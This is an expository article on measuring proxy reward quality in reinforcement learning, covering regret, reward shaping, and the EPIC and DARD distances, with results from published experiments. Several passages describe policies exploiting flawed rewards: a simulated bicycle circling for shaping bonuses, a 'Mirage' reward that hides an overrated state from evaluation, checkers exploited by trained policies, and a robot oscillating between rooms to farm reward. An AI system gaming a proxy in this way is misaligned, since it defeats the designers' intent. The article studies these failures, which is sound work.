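# Measures of Proxy Reward Quality and the Assumption That Errors Only Do Harm

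## Proxy rewards, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour with a reward function and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The true reward is the function that would express exactly what the designers want. Designers can rarely write it down, so they train on a substitute, the proxy reward, and the result depends heavily on how good that proxy is. Some measures of proxy quality compute a distance between the two reward functions. Others count how often the proxy ranks two answers in the wrong order, or track how much true reward is lost as training optimises the proxy harder. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such measures wrongly treat every error in the proxy as harmful, since some errors barely affect training and others speed it up.

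### The setting

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and a transition function $\tau(s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each transition, that is, to each step from $s$ to $s'$ by way of $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from some starting state produces a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

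$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces, and an optimal policy maximizes $J$. $J$ also ranks all policies from worst to best, and much of the theory depends on this ranking rather than on their exact returns.

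Regret is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of a better one. Write $\pi^*$ for a policy that is optimal under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that comes out of training on the proxy. With $J$ computed from the true reward, the regret of $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$$

If the best policy earns a true reward of 10 and the proxy-trained policy $\hat\pi$ earns 7, the regret is 3. The calculation does not use the reward the proxy assigns to $\hat\pi$.

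For language models, an episode usually has a single step, so there is no need for discounting. The prompt $x$ is the state, the complete answer $y$ is the action, and the model receives one reward $R(x,y)$. The language model is itself the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible answer. Training uses policy gradient methods, which take small gradient steps on the model's parameters to raise the expected proxy reward, the average of $\hat R(x,y)$ over prompts and sampled answers. The hope, as Shang and colleagues put it, is that the expected true reward rises too. They define a reward error as any case where $\hat R(x,y)\neq R(x,y)$ for at least one pair of prompt and answer, and deliberately leave open whether the disagreement matters.

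### Where proxies come from

When the goal is a helpful answer or a good summary, no formula for the true reward exists, and developers learn a proxy from people's choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) outlines the procedure. Developers collect a large number of prompts with two answers each and ask human raters which answer they prefer. They then fit a reward model, typically a small network on top of a pretrained language model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

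$$\frac{e^{\hat R(x,y_1)}}{e^{\hat R(x,y_1)}+e^{\hat R(x,y_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance. Once the reward model fits the data, developers train the language model to maximise the reward model's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as playing the role that the environment plays in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers now control the source of reward.

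Mathematics and programming mostly don't escape the problem, even though a program can check the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and their mistakes. A checker that compares a final answer with an answer key tends to reject right answers in an unexpected form. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The answer key has 448/15625, the model answers 0.028672, and the checker marks it wrong although the two numbers are equal. Over 500 problems, that checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model that judged the same task rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones.

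Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, tend to accept incorrect programs because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%. But unit tests can also reject correct programs. In one audit of tests that language models had written for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

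Someone also has to decide what the true reward is before anyone can count errors. Giving full reward to a lucky guess is right if the designers want a correct final answer, but it is an error if they want valid reasoning.

### Three obvious tests of a proxy

Comparing two reward functions is difficult even in the easy case where a researcher has both, which is rare outside benchmarks and toy environments. The most direct method treats each function as a list of numbers, one per transition, and takes the $L_2$ distance between the lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be large when two functions rank policies identically and small when they rank them in reverse. For example, suppose three possible answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the rewards by 100 leaves the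 order of policies unchanged, yet the $L_2$ distance between the original and scaled functions is about 221. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two functions that are only about 0.045 apart, even though the best answer under one is the worst under the other. More generally, for any non-constant $R$, the functions $R$ and $cR$ rank policies identically for every positive $c$ but can be arbitrarily far apart, while $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ rank them in reverse but can be arbitrarily close.

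A second approach, borrowed from ordinary machine learning, is to hold back some transitions or answers as a test set and measure how well the proxy agrees with the true reward on them. The result holds for the distribution the test set came from, but training changes that distribution. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake, and a test set of ordinary answers may contain very few of those. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a checker caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one. This evidence is indirect, because it compares different models rather than stages in the training of one model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives more direct evidence from experiments on mathematical reasoning, in which checkers built from language models were more accurate than rule-based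 ones on a fixed set of answers, but easier to exploit once a policy trained against them.

The remaining option is to train a policy on the proxy and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and list its problems. Training takes a lot of compute, and each new proxy needs a new run. The method can also produce false negatives, where a good proxy looks bad because the learning algorithm got stuck and the policy behaved badly.

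False positives are more worrying. Suppose an agent can reach three states and the user prefers A to B to C, but the proxy ranks them A, C, B. In training the agent goes to A, as the user wishes, so regret is zero. If the environment then changes so that the agent can no longer reach A, it goes to C, the state the user likes least. The proxy had this error during training, but watching the agent go to A could not have revealed it.

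The rollout method measures something people care about, and even Gleave and colleagues train policies to confirm that their distance is predictive. But a researcher who wants a theorem, or a guarantee for a new environment, needs a way to compare the reward functions directly.

### Rewards that order policies alike

$L_2$ distance counts multiplying a reward by 100 as a difference, even though this doesn't change which policies are better. A sensible distance has to leave out harmless differences, meaning those that keep the order of policies the same. There are three kinds.

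**Potential shaping** adds a bonus for moving to a more promising state and takes it back for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, and the second, after discounting, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. With bounded potentials and $\gamma$ below 1, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

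Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show why the subtraction is needed. A bicycle travels along a short road, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. With no discounting, the bicycle can gain more by repeating this for ever than by finishing. This happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, whose simulated bicycle circled near the start because they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a step forward still gives 2 but a step back gives −4. The round trip then gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

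Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, adding any term not of this form may make the resulting policy suboptimal. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a case of shaping, with potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state, so it is not a counterexample.

**Positive scaling** is the case from the $L_2$ example:

$$R_2(s,a,s')=c\,R_1(s,a,s'),\qquad c>0$$

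It multiplies every expected return by $c$, much as paying wages in cents rather than dollars leaves the better-paid job better paid.

**$S'$-redistribution** moves reward around among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. If $\tau(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$, the changes must average out to zero for every state and action:

$$\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_2(s,a,s')-R_1(s,a,s')\bigr)=0$$

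If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which defined the transformation between such rewards, notes that it also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions. Unlike the other two formulas, this one contains the transition function, so the two reward schemes above are no longer equivalent if the odds change from even to 90–10. Whether a difference between rewards is harmless can therefore depend on the environment, and anyone designing a distance between rewards has to account for that or deliberately leave it out.

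Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and $S'$-redistribution turns one into the other. Having the same optimal policies is a weaker condition. The proxy that ranks A, C, B meets this weaker condition as long as A is reachable, but it orders the other policies differently from how the user does.

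The list is shorter in the one-step case of language models. Shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. $S'$-redistribution has no effect, since the prompt and the answer already determine the outcome. Human comparisons cannot determine the shaping constants, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Two reward models can therefore fit the preference data equally well and give quite different raw scores.

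A distance that ignores harmless differences cannot be a metric in the strict mathematical sense, because a metric allows distance zero only between identical objects. The right notion is a pseudometric: a function $d$, never negative, with

$$d(x,x)=0,\qquad d(x,y)=d(y,x),\qquad d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$$

A pseudometric can be zero between two different objects, so $R$ and $100R$ can be at distance zero, as they should be. Distances such as EPIC and STARC work in roughly this way, removing harmless differences and measuring what is left, while simpler measures count errors without removing anything. Both approaches treat any remaining difference from the true reward as harmful, which may not always be correct.

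## EPIC: comparing rewards without knowing the environment

Of the three harmless differences, only $S'$-redistribution depends on the transition function, which designers often don't have, especially for an environment the system has yet to enter. Gleave and colleagues therefore built a distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that ignores shaping and scaling and counts every other difference. Shaping and scaling are harmless in every environment, so EPIC doesn't require the transition function.

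EPIC first converts both rewards to a canonical form that contains no shaping, then correlates the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions.

### Removing the shaping

The canonical form of a reward $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

Capital letters are random draws. $S$ and $S'$ come independently from the same distribution over states, $\mathcal D_S$, and $A$ comes from a distribution over actions, $\mathcal D_A$. So the three added terms are average rewards for a random step from $s'$, from $s$, and from a random state.

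Suppose somebody has shaped $R$ with a potential $\Phi$, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, and write $\bar\Phi$ for the average potential. Each term then has a job:

- $-R(s,A,S')$ cancels the $-\Phi(s)$, because every step out of $s$ contains the same $-\Phi(s)$. It leaves behind $-\gamma\bar\Phi$.
- $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$, because every step out of $s'$ contains $-\Phi(s')$. It leaves behind $\gamma^2\bar\Phi$.
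- $-\gamma R(S,A,S')$ contributes $\gamma\bar\Phi-\gamma^2\bar\Phi$, which clears both leftovers.

Nothing of $\Phi$ remains, so a reward and its shaped copy have exactly the same canonical form.

The formula does not use the transition function, since $S'$ is a random state and not the state that the action would produce. It therefore includes rewards for transitions that cannot happen in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because such transitions may become possible after deployment. However, it requires a learned reward to give sensible values on transitions unlike any in its training data, a weakness that the later distance DARD addresses.

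Shaping cancels for any choice of $\mathcal D_S$ and $\mathcal D_A$. The choice still matters because one unusual reward value can affect the canonical rewards of other transitions. Changing the reward of a single transition $(x,u,x')$ by $\lambda$ shifts the added terms by up to $\lambda(1+\gamma\mathcal D_S(x))\,\mathcal D_A(u)\,\mathcal D_S(x')$. This shift is small when the distributions spread their probability widely.

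### Comparing what is left

EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution $\mathcal D$ and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards on them. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores positive scaling, so this step removes the other harmless difference. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for rewards whose canonical forms are exact opposites. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, rather than 0.5, so a published EPIC distance of 0.6 is poor.

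For example, suppose a robot moves between a depot and a house. The true reward is 4 for each delivery (a trip from the depot to the house) and 0 for anything else. Let $\gamma=0.5$ and all the distributions be uniform. Now shape the reward with a potential of 0 at the depot and 4 at the house.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped copy | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
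| Depot to house | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| House to depot | 0 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Stay at house | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

Under the true reward, a step out of the depot earns 2 on average, a step out of the house 0, and a random step 1, so the delivery's canonical value is $4+0.5(0)-2-0.5(1)=1.5$. Under the shaped copy, those averages are 3, −3 and 0, and the canonical value is the same, $6+0.5(-3)-3-0.5(0)=1.5$. The two canonical forms have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, even if the shaped copy is multiplied by 100. Correlating the two middle columns without the canonical form would have given a distance of about 0.19.

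A proxy that gives a reward of 4 for staying at the house has an EPIC distance of about 0.75 from the true reward. A robot trained on this proxy would make one delivery and then never leave the house.

EPIC equals half the $L_2$ distance between the canonical rewards, each scaled to norm 1, when the coverage distribution draws $s$, $a$ and $s'$ independently from $\mathcal D_S$, $\mathcal D_A$ and $\mathcal D_S$. After differences in shaping and scale are removed, every remaining disagreement therefore adds its square to the total, whether the proxy overrates or underrates a transition.

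Because EPIC is a pseudometric, it obeys the triangle inequality, so proxies can be compared with a stand-in for the true reward. If the true reward takes a lot of effort to query, a benchmark's creators can do that work once to obtain a stand-in within $\epsilon$ of it. Any other proxy's distance from the true reward is then at most $\epsilon$ more than its distance from the stand-in.

### The regret bound

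The main theorem ties the distance to regret. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ optimal for the proxy $\hat R$. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The number $K$ expresses how well that distribution covers the two policies. It has to be large enough that $K\,\mathcal D(s,a,s')$ is at least the probability of the transition $(s,a,s')$ at any time step, under either $\pi^*$ or $\hat\pi$. If a policy is certain to make some transition at some step and that transition has a 1% share of $\mathcal D$, then $K$ must be at least 100. If its share is zero, no $K$ will do and there is no bound. In a finite environment a uniform $\mathcal D$ always works, with $K$ no larger than the number of states squared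 times the number of actions.

The bound is loose. For the robot that parks at the house, $K$ is 4, $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is 2, and the theorem limits the regret to 192. Starting from the depot, the best policy earns 5.33 in total and the proxy's policy earns 4, so the actual regret is 1.33. The distance would have to be below about 0.02 for the bound to rule anything out here. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does, in any environment for which $K$ stays finite.

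The requirement on $K$ is awkward in practice because it includes $\hat\pi$. A researcher has to cover the transitions that a policy will make after fully optimising the proxy, but EPIC was meant to avoid the need to find that policy. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions as a compromise. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, so it gives no information about a policy partway through training or about how quickly training makes progress.

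Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward, and regret is zero however bad the proxy is. A lower bound therefore requires a particular environment. The STARC paper fixes one, and proves that EPIC is neither sound nor complete under the paper's stricter definitions.

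### Tests on rewards written by hand

No other distance that ignored shaping existed in 2020, so Gleave and colleagues made two baselines.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) applies the same Pearson formula to the returns of whole episodes rather than to canonical rewards. It is easy to compute, but shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every return. If there is more than one starting state, a large enough potential can dominate the returns and give ERC almost any value.

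Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the one nearest to the other reward, then divides the distance between them by the distance an all-zero reward would get. Outside tiny environments, the search needs gradient descent, which may not find the nearest version. Swapping the two rewards can also change the result, so NPEC isn't a pseudometric.

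The four tasks for hand-written rewards were a 3×3 grid, a point mass on a line, and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the grid, two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy as long as moves always succeed. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though agents trained on them in the non-slippery grid would behave the same way.

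On the line, the agent accelerates left or right and tries to reach the middle. One reward is 1 near the middle, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC estimated the distance between them as less than 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC 0.56 for an equivalent pair. On the two robots, search errors often pushed NPEC above 1, its theoretical maximum. ERC did better than EPIC in one respect in Hopper. It gave smaller distances when a running reward and a backflipping reward both rewarded movement in the same direction, while EPIC put every such pair about 0.71 apart, regardless of direction.

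EPIC was also fast. A reduced version made 25 comparisons on the line in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. NPEC took over eight hours and had intervals as wide as 0.32. Training policies would have taken about four hours. Speed remains an argument for EPIC over some of its successors. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) objects that STARC distances rely on value functions, which can take about as much computation as the policy learning that a direct comparison is meant to avoid.

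### Predicting return in an unseen maze

The more important test used learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data in PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned one by regression on the true reward's values and one from preferences between short trajectories. They learned the other two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. One AIRL reward scored only states, while the other scored both states and actions.

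"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measures each reward's distance from the true one in the training maze, using three coverage distributions, which come from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two. It then reports the returns of new policies trained on each reward, with nine runs apiece, in the training maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. A policy from the training maze runs into the wall in the test maze, so a good result there has to come from the reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

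| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
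| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside for now, low distance went with high return in both mazes. Four learned rewards, two clearly good and two clearly bad, are weak evidence for a general claim, but distance and regret were also closely correlated across checkpoints from reward training.

In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than policies trained on the true reward, earning −5.0 against −6.6, and the 95% intervals don't overlap (−5.2 to −4.9 against −7.1 to −5.8). No distance can reflect this result, because the true reward is always at distance zero from itself and so a proxy can never rank above it. This is only one toy maze, though, and the reason could be mundane, such as a learned reward that happened to suit the training algorithm.

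Changing the coverage distribution changed EPIC's distances for the four learned rewards by no more than a factor of two and never changed their order. The baselines varied much more. Under random coverage, NPEC put the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as it put the preference reward, but only twice as far under expert coverage. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to 1.5.

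EPIC could still rank rewards wrongly if the coverage distribution was extreme. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a tiny square that did not contain the goal, the regression reward, one of the two good ones, had an EPIC distance of 0.705. This was worse than the 0.558 for an AIRL reward that produced useless policies.

Mirage, the last row of the table, is a reward designed to defeat all these methods. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage go to that state and perform terribly. A random policy rarely gets that far and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards under random coverage and perfect under expert coverage. Only the mixture exposes the flaw, because it gets around the wall and then wanders.

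This doesn't contradict the regret bound, since a coverage distribution that almost never includes the mirage makes $K$ enormous. But Mirage is a small example of the error that designers fear most, a rare and badly overrated outcome that optimisation will steer towards. Two of three reasonable-looking coverage distributions missed it. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test, including training a policy and watching it, likewise cannot detect errors in transitions it never visits.

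### Later uses

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances such as EPIC for offline evaluation when a dataset comes with true rewards. Most published uses fit that description, though often with a simpler formula than the original.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplification in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated humanoid by rewarding it for how closely its rendered image matched a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", as measured by CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. Both this reward and the human labels they compared it with depend only on the state the agent reaches, so the average reward for a random step is the same from every state. The three added terms then combine into a single constant, and EPIC becomes the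 Pearson distance between the raw rewards.

For the kneeling task, the distance to human labels fell smoothly across four CLIP models of increasing size, but the trained humanoid's success rate jumped from 0% with each of the three smaller models to 100% with the largest. The distance ranked the models correctly, but nobody could have predicted from it which one would work.

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the simplified formula to a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, including household tasks and web shopping. Methods must estimate at each step how close the agent is to its goal. The paper's own method, StateFactory, uses a language model to break each observation into objects and attributes, then measures how similar these are to the goal. Its average distance was 0.297 (lower is better), against 0.322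 for the best language model that judged progress directly. A reward that rises with every step scored 0.540, and an existing trained critic scored 0.738, slightly worse than no correlation.

Adding StateFactory's reward to an agent that had relied on its own reasoning raised success from 34% to 56% on the household tasks. This compares having a reward with having none, so we can't tell from it whether the improvement from 0.322 to 0.297 had any practical benefit.

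In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), Kim, Yoo and Woo use EPIC during training. They start with demonstrations by two experts with different priorities, such as speed and energy efficiency, and look for policies in between. They learn new rewards with a penalty for deviating from chosen EPIC distances to the two experts' rewards, and use the regret bound to argue that the resulting policies have limited regret.

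Coverage is a weak point in several of these applications. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports distances of 0.47 to 0.54 for its robot rewards on four simulated tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three earlier methods. It measured these distances on rollouts from a policy trained with expert demonstrations, which is much like the expert coverage that made Mirage look perfect in PointMaze.

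*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports the largest test so far of whether distance predicts performance, and finds that it doesn't. The study covers systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, looks at the result and revises the code. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the rewards from four such systems were 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four MuJoCo tasks, mostly simulated locomotion, they were at 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Although the language models' rewards clearly resembled the reference, how close they were had almost nothing to do with the trained policy's score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. Over five rounds of revision on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations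 of system and task and rose in ten.

Some of this may come from the set-up. The study kept only the best reward from each round, which narrows the range, and it sampled its 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, so errors on other transitions would not show up. In PointMaze the good and bad rewards were an order of magnitude apart, and EPIC may be better at telling good rewards from terrible ones than from slightly better ones. It may also be that when rewards are roughly right, their remaining differences from the reference are often harmless, and some help the policy learn. EPIC counts all of these differences toward the distance in the same way.

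## DARD: using knowledge of the environment

EPIC's canonical form includes rewards for impossible transitions. A learned reward has no training data for these transitions, so its values there can be almost arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward's value for this step affects the EPIC distance. The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to stay close to transitions that can happen.

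### The formula

DARD has the same four terms as EPIC's canonical form but draws the random states differently:

$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr]$$

$A$ is still a random action. $S'$ is now a state that a random action produces from $s$, and $S''$ is a state that a random action produces from $s'$. In EPIC, both would be random states from anywhere in the environment. Shaping cancels much as it does in EPIC, but over different steps:

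- $-R(s,A,S')$ averages only over steps from $s$ to the states that can follow it, so it leaves behind a multiple of those successors' average potential, not of the average over all states.
- $\gamma R(s',A,S'')$ does the same for $s'$ and its successors.
- $-\gamma R(S',A,S'')$ clears both leftovers. In EPIC the leftovers are the same for every transition, so a single constant clears them. In DARD they depend on $s$ and $s'$, so this term has to use steps from the successors of $s$ to the successors of $s'$, and some of those steps may be impossible.

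Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one cell at a time and has just gone from cell 3 to cell 4. The successors of cell 3 are 2 and 4, and those of cell 4 are 3 and 5, so the last term includes a jump from 2 to 5, which the robot can't make. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that such steps are much closer to possible than the ones in EPIC, which would include jumps of 99 cells in a corridor of 100.

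After this, DARD takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards, just as EPIC does.

### An impossible step that changes the EPIC distance

Suppose a robot in room A can go to room B or room C, and from either of those it can only return to A. The true reward is 1 for going from A to B and 0 for everything else. A learned reward agrees with it on all four possible steps but gives 6 for going from B to C, which the robot can't do. We compute EPIC with $\gamma=0.9$, drawing its random states uniformly and comparing the rewards only on the four possible steps.

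| Step | EPIC form, true reward | EPIC form, learned reward | DARD form, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.57 | 1.77 | 0.5 |
| A to C | −0.43 | −1.03 | −0.5 |
| B to A | 0.20 | −2.40 | 0 |
| C to A | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0 |

The reward of 6 raises the average reward for a random step out of B from 0 to 2. This lowers the canonical reward for leaving B and raises it for arriving there. It also changes the overall average, which shifts all the other canonical rewards. The correlation drops to 0.54 and the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.48, although every policy earns the same under both rewards. DARD never uses the step from B to C in this example, so its distance stays at 0.

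### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding balls that move around at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They compared the true reward with five proxies:

- a shaped copy of the true reward;
- the same shaped copy with random noise on impossible transitions;
- a network trained by regression on the shaped copy;
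- a similar network whose training data also included randomly paired, mostly impossible transitions;
- a network trained on preferences between trajectories.

They then trained a policy on each reward and measured the true reward it earned. These are the averages over five runs, with distances measured on transitions from a random policy:

| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
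|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy with noise | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, with impossible steps | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards are the best evidence that impossible transitions cause the problem. In Bouncing Balls they produced equally good policies, but the ordinary one had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, about the same as an unrelated reward. Training on impossible transitions as well reduced the distance to 0.014. This effect is probably larger than usual, because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls networks input features that are unreliable on impossible transitions.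 In Reacher, where the networks received the plain states and actions, the gap was smaller, with distances of 0.182 for the ordinary reward and 0.027 for the one also trained on impossible transitions.

Reacher also has the only proxy that failed badly. The policy trained on the preference reward earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression reward. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, although the gap between its distances is within the noise of five runs. DARD ranked them correctly under both random and expert coverage. But nobody could have predicted from DARD distances of 0.050 and 0.064 that one policy would earn less than half as much as the other. DARD distances can't be compared across environments either, since a proxy with a distance of 0.110 did no visible damage in Bouncing Balls.

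In Bouncing Balls, all five proxies led to higher true returns than the true reward did. The true reward is positive only near the goal, while the shaped copy also rewards progress towards it. Wulfe and colleagues suggest that learned rewards also have this advantage. As with the preference reward in the EPIC experiments, neither distance can measure the improvement.

A larger test in Reacher used 128 rewards with random weights on the distance to the target, the size of the arm's movements and a bonus for reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Some exceptions were rewards close to the true one that produced poor policies, usually because most of the reward came from the bonus and the arm rarely reached the target. In earlier experiments, training on such rewards took longer but eventually succeeded.

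### The price of a transition model

DARD needs a model of the environment's dynamics, which EPIC was designed to do without. It also takes more computation than EPIC. In Bouncing Balls, computing the last term alone required averaging over 4,096 imagined transitions for each real one.

If nobody knows the dynamics, a network can learn them from data. When Wulfe and colleagues did this, the distances hardly changed in Bouncing Balls, but in Reacher with expert coverage they fell from 0.184 to 0.143 for the regression reward and from 0.251 to 0.210 for the preference reward. The learned rewards looked better than they were because the network overestimated how far the arm's tip would move. This often put the tip clearly outside the target zone, where rewards are easier to predict.

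DARD gives a reward and its shaped copy a distance of zero even when the transition model is wrong, because the potentials cancel whatever the model predicts. For other pairs, a wrong model can make the distance too large or too small. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions could then appear equivalent, unless the dataset contains collisions.

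Even a perfect model describes only the current environment. Suppose a door opens between rooms B and C. A robot that optimises the learned reward will go back and forth between them for ever, collecting 6 each time it goes from B to C. Starting from A, it earns a true reward of 1, while the best policy earns about 5.3. EPIC's distance of 0.48 would have been a useful warning, but DARD's was 0. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for physical settings such as driving and robotics, where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between training and deployment. They suggest, for example, using it to compare a retrained reward with the previous version before deploying it.

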